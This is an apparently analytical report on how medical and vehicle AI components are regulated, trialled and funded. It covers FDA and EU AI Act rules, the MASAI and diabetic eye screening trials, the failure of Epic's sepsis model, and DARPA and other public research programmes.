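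The FDA now considers the urgency of a decision under the fourth condition instead of the third, on the grounds that a doctor in a hurry may be unable to review the basis for the advice. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) concludes that the overall approach is the same and that the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), the agency also now weighs automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestions, under the fourth condition.

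Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call it unusual that the FDA made such changes without first asking for public comment. They also note that the agency's commissioner presented the revision as a way to promote AI innovation, although the document never specifically mentions AI. The blog post *Clinical decision support* (DocNotes, 2026) agrees that clinicians should understand why software recommends something, but warns that explanations will vary in quality and that more sophisticated software can now operate without oversight if it "explains itself well enough". The DocNotes warning seems the most serious objection. A simple remedy would be to require makers who rely on the exemption to run a trial in which clinicians receive some deliberately wrong recommendations, and to publish how many of these the clinicians followed.

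### Articles 13 to 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets the same requirements for every "high-risk" system, whether or not its program is readable. Three of the articles containing these requirements closely concern predictability and interpretability.

| Article | What the system needs | Example for a scan reader |
|---|---|---|
| 13, transparency | Operation clear enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately, with instructions on accuracy, limits and foreseeable risks | The instructions report accuracy by patient group and name the scanners tested |
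| 14, human oversight | A design that lets people monitor it, stay aware of automation bias, disregard its output and stop it | A radiologist can overrule the program and knows when it tends to fail |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | An appropriate and consistent level of each, declared accuracy figures, and protection against faults and attacks | The program rejects damaged images and resists tampering |

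None of the three articles bans opaque models. The instructions must describe features that help explain the output only "where applicable", so a maker whose program has no such features can presumably still comply. Article 15 sets no failure rate and leaves standards and assessors to decide what is "appropriate". The Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain individual decisions, but only when the system is on a separate list of sensitive uses. That list includes programs that decide the order of treatment in emergency care, but not ordinary scan readers, which count as high-risk because they are regulated products that need an outside assessment.

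### The delay to 2028, and why cars are separate

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments, postponed these duties. Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* gives 27 July 2026 as the date it took effect, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that it is in force. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the list of sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The date for regulated products was originally 2 August 2027.

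The AI Act nearly stopped applying directly to medical devices. Annex I lists product laws in two sections. The Act applies directly to products under Section A, but for those under Section B, the EU has to add the requirements to each product's own law. In March, the European Parliament voted to move the Section A products, including medical devices, to Section B, as IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"* reports. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus provisional deal announced* explains that the final agreement exempted machinery from direct application but not medical devices, so device makers will probably have to follow both the AI Act and the medical device rules. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* treats the question as settled.

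The companies that assess medical devices in Europe, called notified bodies, are worried about capacity. Their association, Team-NB, warns that they may need a new designation under the AI Act, and that almost two years have passed with little done to set up national procedures. It also notes that device makers would have faced the same requirements if the device laws had moved to a different section of the Act, because the EU would have written the requirements into those laws instead. The choice of section therefore mainly affects who assesses a device and under which procedure.

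Cars and aircraft have been in Section B from the start. An authority approves each car type against detailed technical rules, many of which come from UN agreements, and a second, general set of requirements could conflict with them. Medical device law is more like the AI Act, setting broad requirements that manufacturers meet mostly by following standards. The EU must take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules, so a pedestrian detector may eventually have to meet requirements similar to those in Articles 13 to 15. The two are treated differently because of how EU product law developed, not because a scan reader was judged more dangerous.

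### The MASAI mammography trial

Regulators mostly see how accurate an AI program is on stored cases. To learn whether it helps patients, researchers have to compare care with and without it. The largest such trial in breast screening is MASAI, in Sweden, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, according to Lund University, a program marked suspicious areas and gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it.

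*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the latest results, which cover interval cancers. These cancers appear between screening rounds or within two years of the last one, and they are the best available measure of what screening missed.

| Outcome | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
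| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Interval cancers (number) | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity (share of all these cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) adds that, in earlier results, AI reduced radiologists' reading work by 44 percent. The trial's main aim was to show that interval cancers did not become much more common, and HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports that it succeeded. The rate was 12 percent lower with AI, but because the trial had only 175 interval cancers, the true difference could be from about 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. The claim about aggressive cancers rests on even fewer cases, because it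 concerns subgroups of those 175.

The rise in sensitivity, which epocrates reports as statistically significant, is harder to interpret. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer interval cancers occurred. Many of the additional cancers would therefore have appeared more than two years later, or never. Finding the late-appearing cancers early may save lives, while finding those that would never have appeared leads to unnecessary treatment. Both raise the sensitivity figure. Later screening rounds should help to separate them, since cancers found early in one round should be missing from the next.

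The MASAI trial is strong evidence that the AI program it tested, used as it was in the trial, lets radiologists do much less reading without missing many more cancers. This evidence does not depend on the model being interpretable. The trial used one AI system with one make of mammography machine in one country, so a hospital with different equipment should still check the program locally.

### Autonomous screening for diabetic eye disease

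LumineticsCore, formerly IDx-DR, works without a doctor, whereas in MASAI a radiologist still read every mammogram. The system examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes and either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in a year. The FDA authorised it in 2018 through the De Novo route, and IntuitionLabs describes it as the first autonomous AI diagnostic system.

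In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system…*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested an AI system for detecting diabetic retinopathy on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Staff with no background in eye imaging took the photographs, and an independent reading centre determined the correct diagnoses from more detailed images. The system detected 87.2 percent of the patients with more than mild disease, against a target of 85 percent, and correctly cleared 90.7 percent of the others, against a target of 82.5 percent. Because only about 200 patients had more than mild disease, the uncertainty range for the detection rate is about 82 to 91 percent, so the true rate could be below the target.

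The system is partly interpretable. Separate detectors look for kinds of damage that an eye doctor would recognise, and another algorithm combines their results. This may have made the system easier to accept, but the main evidence was the trial, which tested it in the setting where clinics would use it.

An AI test that misses one case in eight can still find more cases than a specialist if many more patients complete it. Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to an AI test at their ordinary clinic visit or a referral to an eye doctor. Within six months, everyone in the AI group had completed an eye examination, compared with 22 percent of the referral group. At those rates, the AI would find about four times as many cases as a specialist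 who detected every case among the patients who came. The trial measured completed examinations, not eyesight, so the benefit to patients remains a plausible inference.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, is easier to treat if doctors notice it early. Epic, a large US supplier of electronic health records, developed a model that uses these records to calculate each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it without any FDA review of its accuracy. Epic reported that, when comparing a random patient with sepsis to a random patient without it, the model gave the patient with sepsis a higher score 76 to 83 percent of the time.

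*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. When a stay with sepsis was compared with one without, the model gave the higher score to the one with sepsis 63 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. At the alert level the hospital used, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18 percent), and only one in eight of those alerts was for a patient who had sepsis. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis (67 percent).

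Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before they use it. Tuning the alert threshold would change the balance between missed cases and false alarms, but it could not raise the 63 percent, which does not depend on the threshold. The model might have done better if it had been retrained or judged by a different definition of sepsis.

A later study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024), suggests a reason for the failure. It found that Epic's model ranked patients correctly 87 percent of the time when judged on its scores from the whole hospital stay. This fell to 62 percent using only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53 percent using only those from before a doctor ordered a blood culture. The model had apparently learned to recognise when doctors already suspected sepsis. As in the pneumonia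 records, the doctors' actions had shaped the data.

A clear list of the model's inputs might have led a doctor to suspect this, because some inputs reflected what staff had already ordered. But the hospital discovered the failure without understanding the model, by comparing the model's scores with its own patients' outcomes. The failure was found late because nobody outside the company had to make this comparison before hospitals started using the model. DocNotes reports that the reviewable-advice exemption in the 2026 guidance does not cover software that detects sepsis from real-time data, so a new model of this kind should now need FDA review.

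### Few trials, and what recalls reveal

Trials like MASAI are rare. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registers and publications for every device on the FDA's list up to December 2025. Only 34 devices (2.5 percent) had a registered prospective trial, and three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. The search may have missed trials that didn't name the device, and a program that only sharpens an image hardly needs a trial that measures deaths. Lunde attributes the shortage of trials to financial incentives, the difficulty of running trials at several hospitals, and approval by comparison with older devices.

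Recalls provide some evidence of what goes wrong after authorisation. A review of 691 AI devices, cited by IntuitionLabs, found that makers had recalled 5.8 percent of them, mostly for software defects. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined 950 devices and found 182 recalls involving 60 of them, or 6.3 percent. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause, and about 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Many recalls end with a software correction rather than the product being withdrawn.

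These percentages probably understate the lifetime risk of a recall because many of the devices are new. About 60 percent of the entries on the FDA's September list date from 2023 or later. A recall rate also differs from a failure rate because it counts only the faults that somebody noticed and reported. If a program misses slightly more tumours after a scanner upgrade, nobody may ever notice. The Epic model was in use for years before an outside team published a large test of it.

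According to the Congressional Research Service, the FDA asked for comments in September 2025 on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use, and Congress has told it to report on whether it needs new powers to do so. The agency has also considered exempting several types of AI radiology device from premarket notification. These exemptions would be easier to justify if monitoring in hospitals were already working.

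### Explanations, trial evidence and liability

Surveys suggest that patients care more about who is responsible for a decision than about how a model works. *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ploug et al., 2021) asked 1,027 people in Denmark to choose repeatedly between hypothetical AI systems, then calculated from their choices how much weight each feature of the systems carried. A doctor's responsibility for the final decision carried 47 percent of the weight, the system's ability to explain its decision 27 percent, and testing for discrimination 15 percent. These weights depend on the options offered, since a feature counts for little if the options barely differ on it.

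When people must choose between accuracy and explanations, they sometimes prefer accuracy. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two British citizens' juries, with 36 members in total, that heard from experts and then considered several cases. For diagnosing strokes and matching donated kidneys to patients, the jurors generally preferred a more accurate system to one that could explain its decisions. For hiring and criminal justice, they valued explanations at least as much as accuracy. This fits the earlier argument that the case for readable models is strongest where a person needs to contest a decision, since a stroke patient mostly needs the diagnosis to be right.

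Clinicians want explanations for more practical reasons. For *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni and colleagues interviewed ten clinicians in intensive and emergency care. The clinicians wanted to know which facts about the patient had driven a prediction, so that they could justify acting on it, and for which patients the model was likely to fail. The second request is for predictability, and a good model card could meet it. In a 2024 American Medical Association survey of nearly 1,200 US physicians, 47 percent ranked stronger oversight as the regulatory step that would most increase their trust in AI tools.

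Doctors also have reason to worry about liability. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), mock jurors were more likely to side against a radiologist who missed an abnormality if an AI program had detected it. This risk encourages radiologists to follow the program even when they believe it is wrong, which weakens the human oversight that US and EU rules rely on. Telling the jurors how often the program raised false alarms reduced the effect, so a published error rate can protect a doctor who has good reason to overrule the program.

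The maker of LumineticsCore has accepted liability for the system's diagnoses and carries malpractice insurance to cover them. Accepting liability is easier when the program is autonomous, because no doctor shares the decision. The arrangement gives patients someone to hold responsible and gives the company and its insurer a financial reason to find out how often the program is wrong.

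## Public research funding and its effect on readiness

Regulators and clinicians want evidence that a learned component works where people will use it, and that evidence is expensive. Governments have paid for research on the problem since the 1980s. Engineers use technology readiness levels, a scale from 1 to 9, to describe how close a technology is to being used. NASA devised the scale in the 1970s, and the US Department of Defense later adopted it.

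| Level | What the developers have shown | Example for a pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | The idea works in principle | A network finds people in a public set of photographs |
| 4 | A component works in the laboratory | It finds them in recorded driving video |
| 5 and 6 | A component, then a prototype, works in realistic conditions | A test car brakes for dummies on a track, in rain and at dusk |
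| 7 | A prototype works in real use | Cars with safety drivers use it in a city |
| 8 and 9 | The finished system qualifies for use, then works in service | Customers ride in the cars |

A readiness level is less informative for a learned component than for a pump, because it holds only for the conditions of the test. The racing drone that beat the Swiss champion was ready for one track, but no longer ready after a slight change to that track. The scale also does not measure failure rate, so a self-driving car can reach level 9 by driving in a city for years, even if it fails far too often for an aircraft.

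### Why learned components stall

Carchidi cites Mary Cummings, a specialist in autonomous systems, who argues that generative AI went from the laboratory to the market without passing through readiness levels 4 to 6. Military drones, by comparison, had 30 years of development. For car and aircraft components, the problem is instead that few people have a good reason to do the work at those levels.

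University researchers get much more credit for a new method that beats others on a public dataset than for spending two years learning that an existing method fails in sleet. The National Academies found that machine-learning researchers mostly evaluate models in isolation, and that methods for evaluating a whole system in its setting are "largely a green field". Companies have a reason to test their own products this way but little reason to publish the results, because competitors would benefit and lawyers could use a record of failures against them.

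The US aviation regulator funded the development of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that exists in two versions. The version that stores its advice in tables became a US industry standard in 2020. The other version, which compresses those tables into neural networks, became the standard test case for verifiers and remains a research problem. This is partly because a later analysis found the early networks unsafe, and probably also because anyone with a working table had little reason to pay for better networks.

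This is one case, and nobody seems to have counted how many projects reach each readiness level. Products can also reach the market without much of the testing expected at the middle levels. In medicine, few of the AI devices on the FDA's list had a registered prospective trial.

### The programmes and their budgets

DARPA, the US military's research agency, has funded two large programmes, the first on interpretability and the second, soon after, on predictability. *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021) gives the first programme's aim as helping users to understand, trust and effectively manage AI systems. DARPA (2017) then announced Assured Autonomy, which sought guarantees about the safety of vehicles with learned components. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2018) describes Assured Autonomy as an outgrowth of Explainable AI.

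| Programme | Sponsor | Years | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI | DARPA | 2017 to 2021 | $73 million up to the 2020 request | Prototype systems that explain their outputs |
| Assured Autonomy | DARPA | Announced 2017 | $59 million up to the 2020 request | Verification and monitoring tools, methods for safety cases |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | US National Science Foundation (NSF), with Open Philanthropy | From 2023 | About $20 million | University grants |
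| KI Absicherung | German economy ministry and industry | 2019 to 2022 | About €41 million | Methods and simulated data for a pedestrian detector's safety case |
| Confiance.ai | French state and industry | 2021 to 2024 | About €45 million | Engineering methods and software tools |
| Trustworthy Autonomous Systems | UK Research and Innovation | From 2020 | About £33 million | A network of university research centres |
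| Safeguarded AI | ARIA, a UK research agency | From 2024 | About £59 million | Aims at mathematical guarantees for AI systems |

Only the two DARPA sums come from budget documents. The other figures are approximate, and even DARPA's are not final. The agency requested $22.0 million for Explainable AI in 2019, but its *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) lists $18.8 million for that year, and the document's 2020 figures are requests. ARPA-H, the US health research agency, also has a programme, PRECISE-AI, to detect and correct clinical AI tools whose performance has declined in use.

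Public budgets can change before a field trial ends. In May 2025, the Trump administration asked Congress to cut the NSF's budget by more than half. Congress kept most of the money, but a university planning a five-year trial has to consider that the next request may succeed.

### What the DARPA programmes produced

DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* describes the program's goal as "continual assurance", meaning that engineers would assemble evidence of safety at design time and the system would keep checking and updating that evidence in operation. The agency promised publicly available tools for both military and commercial use.

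*Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023), a paper from the DARPA programme, estimates confidence in a learned component with Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that gives a range with each prediction. The range typically widens for inputs far from the known examples. The result feeds into a "dynamic assurance case", a safety case that changes as evidence arrives and so would be less likely to go out of date than an ordinary one. UL 4600, the US standard for autonomous products, calls for something similar. It is hard to trace the influence of research on standards because a resemblance like this does not show that the standard took the idea from DARPA.

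The National Academies credit Assured Autonomy with a "pivotal role" in advancing the verification of systems with learned components. That is probably right, given how much verifiers have improved since 2017, but the praise is not fully independent, because the committee's chair, George Pappas, co-wrote Verisig, one of the two verification methods the report cites as examples. Verifiers are also still far from able to verify the detectors in a working car.

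There is less evidence that Explainable AI achieved its main aim of helping users manage AI. The larger trials described earlier found no good evidence that heat maps help doctors catch a program's errors, so in medicine, at least, explanations have not yet made users much better at this. The programme's retrospective is not independent enough to settle how well the programme did in other fields, because two of the four authors worked at DARPA and one of them, Gunning, had managed the programme.

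### Paying for tests instead of methods

The best case for public funding is DARPA's driverless-vehicle competitions, which predate both programmes. In 2004, DARPA offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle was fastest over a desert course of about 140 miles. No vehicle got further than eight miles. A year later, five vehicles finished a similar course, and Stanford's won $2 million. In 2007, six finished a course through mock city streets with other traffic. Google started its car project, which became Waymo, in 2009 with engineers from the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams. TechTalks' *Inside DARPA's effort to create explainable artificial intelligence* (2019) credits the 2004 race with setting the stage for today's self-driving cars.

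DARPA set the place, date and task but let the teams choose their methods. Every vehicle therefore went through something like a level 6 test in public, and a team could not hide a failure by choosing an easier dataset.

DARPA's earlier Strategic Computing Initiative, which ran from 1983 to 1993, relied heavily on hand-written rules and funded an Autonomous Land Vehicle. Carchidi recounts that critics warned in 1984 that such systems would "act inappropriately in unanticipated situations". The vehicle could eventually follow roads slowly, but DARPA dropped it before the end of the decade, and the army never used one. The initiative also funded Carnegie Mellon, whose vehicles later raced in the desert. That funding would have looked wasted in 1990 but might not have by 2010.

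The closest medical equivalent to the races is MASAI, the Swedish mammography trial. A company had developed the program, and Swedish public and charitable funds paid to test how well it worked in screening. The company had little reason to pay for a trial with more than 100,000 women if regulators would accept tests on stored scans.

A fair objection is that I picked examples that worked. There are surely publicly funded tests that changed nothing.

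### The National Academies research agenda

Open Philanthropy, a foundation known for its work on the risks of advanced AI, paid for the National Academies study. Its funding did not obviously shape the result, since the committee left those wider risks out of its scope. The committee's membership probably mattered more. Of the ten members who served to the end, eight worked at universities, one at IBM and one at Microsoft. None worked for a regulator or for a maker of cars, aircraft or medical devices, so the committee could be expected to recommend research.

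It lists ten gaps, which fall into six groups.

| Subject | Gaps | What the committee wants |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 2 | Tools to specify and collect training data, and public benchmarks for dangerous tasks |
| Learning methods | 1 | Training that holds up when the mix of scenarios changes |
| Shortcuts and explanations | 2 | Ways to prevent or detect false patterns, and explanations that take less labour |
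| Uncertainty | 2 | Calibrated ranges for complicated outputs, such as the paths of everyone near a car |
| Verification | 1 | Proofs for larger networks and for properties beyond small pixel changes |
| Evaluation | 2 | Tests of whole systems throughout their life, and measures specific to each task |

The proposal for benchmarks is the most concrete. A normal benchmark counts errors. The National Academies want each dataset divided into scenarios, with a severity of harm for each, so that researchers can compute

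risk = sum over scenarios of (probability × error rate × severity).

The aim is to keep this below a tolerable level for every plausible mix of scenarios. Suppose detector A errs in 0.1 percent of daytime encounters and 2 percent of those at night, while detector B errs in 0.3 and 1 percent. An error at night does five times as much harm. If a tenth of encounters happen at night, A has the lower error rate, 0.29 percent against 0.37. But A's risk is 1.09 units of harm per 100 encounters and B's is 0.77. If night encounters rise to 40 percent, the figures are 4.06 and 2.18. An ordinary leaderboard built on the first mix would put the more dangerous detector on top. (These numbers are invented, and somebody would have to agree on the severities.)

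Most of the gaps require new methods, which are developed at the lower readiness levels. The middle levels depend more on other National Academies recommendations outside the list of ten, including representative testing grounds, accurate simulations of particular systems and independent analysis of incidents. The summary does not rank the gaps or recommendations, or estimate what they would cost. An earlier workshop report, *Assured Autonomy* (2020), had already called for a national research strategy on assurance, which was lacking.

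### The New Lines proposal

In March 2026, the New Lines Institute, a US think tank, published Carchidi's proposal that the federal government spend about $1.5 billion over five years on neuro-symbolic AI, the hybrid systems described earlier, for safety-critical uses. Spending would start at $200 million and rise every year. Steady growth would be about 20 percent a year, bringing spending to about $420 million in the fifth year. The first year's spending would be almost four times what DARPA requested for Explainable AI and Assured Autonomy together in 2020.

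Carchidi also wants the NSF to set up a research institute with $80 million to $100 million over five years, and two government working groups. One group would plan how to evaluate hybrid systems, and the other would consider "autonomy readiness levels" for systems that act on their own in changing conditions. The readiness levels seem worth having even without the other proposals, provided that each level specifies the conditions it covers.

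The premise is that machine learning on its current path will not become reliable enough. Most of Carchidi's evidence concerns language models. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8 percent of standard block-stacking problems but only 23.6 percent of those that needed at least 20 steps. GPT-4o's accuracy on a general-knowledge test differed by 45.6 percent depending on which character separated the examples. Both models date from 2024, and their successors are much better. More importantly, these failures involve prompt formatting and long plans, which a pedestrian detector does not use. A detector fails on images unlike its training data, and the language-model results are weak evidence about that kind of failure.

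Carchidi also relies on the National Academies' finding that machine learning alone cannot close the gap to safety-critical error rates, but the committee recommended designing systems that tolerate the learned component's errors. Carchidi objects that an error-prone component threatens the whole system, while a completely isolated one adds little. But some designs fall between these extremes, such as a planner with a simple backup controller. Waymo's injury record also shows that a system full of imperfect networks can do better than human drivers. Carchidi's premise therefore looks wrong if the standard is human performance, though it may be right if the standard is 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, which no learned component has come close to demonstrating.

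Even then, hybrids would help only where people can write the rules. When a language model writes a mathematical proof and a conventional program checks it, the combination can be extremely reliable, because the checker has an exact definition of a correct proof. A program can't check pedestrian detection in the same way, because nobody has an exact definition of a pedestrian.

A better argument for the proposal is that it hedges the bet on neural networks. Companies already spend heavily on them, so public money makes more difference where companies spend little. Carchidi points out that the NSF funded John Hopfield's work on neural networks in the 1980s, when they too were a long shot. This argument doesn't depend on the premise, but it supports a modest programme better than one of $1.5 billion. DARPA had already asked in 2022 for proposals to "deeply integrate symbolic reasoning with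 data-driven machine learning", and it would be sensible to assess the results of that work before spending many times more.

### Three explanations of readiness

Public research may explain why some learned components are in use and others are not. Private funding is another possible explanation, and there is far more of it. Waymo raised $5.6 billion in one round in 2024, about 40 times what DARPA had budgeted for its two programmes up to 2020. Waymo also has a record of hundreds of millions of driverless miles, which no university could buy. But money alone is not enough. General Motors closed Cruise's robotaxi service after spending more than $10 billion on the company.

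A third explanation is that components become ready when somebody competent demands evidence and there is a place to produce it. LumineticsCore, the eye test, went through a clinical trial before the FDA authorised it. Epic's sepsis model needed no FDA review and was in use for years before its first large outside test. This comparison supports regulatory review, but it covers only two products, and predicting sepsis is harder than detecting eye disease.

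The explanations overlap, since driverless cars needed the DARPA races, then Google's money, then state permits. The cases above support only a guess about whether the next hundred million dollars would improve readiness most if spent on public research, private development or permitting. Better data could settle the disagreement.

Evaluators of research grants could compare proposals that narrowly won funding with those that narrowly lost, because the two groups should be of similar quality. They would check how many in each group reached a field test within, say, seven years. If funding raised the share from 15 to 30 percent, they would need about 120 proposals in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A single programme doesn't provide that many, so funders would have to pool their records, including those of rejected proposals.

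Shared test sites are easier to study, because an operator with more applicants than space could allocate some places by lottery and later compare the winners' progress with the losers'. The EU's AI Act provides a rough natural experiment on the effect of regulators, since its requirements will apply to medical devices in the EU from August 2028 but not in the United States. If regulators' demands for evidence drive readiness, makers that sell in the EU should start running more hospital tests than those that sell only in the United States.

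The effect of operating data is the hardest to isolate, because the companies that have driven the most miles also tend to have the most money. Researchers would need each company's mileage, spending and failures for every software release, and even Waymo does not publish all of this.
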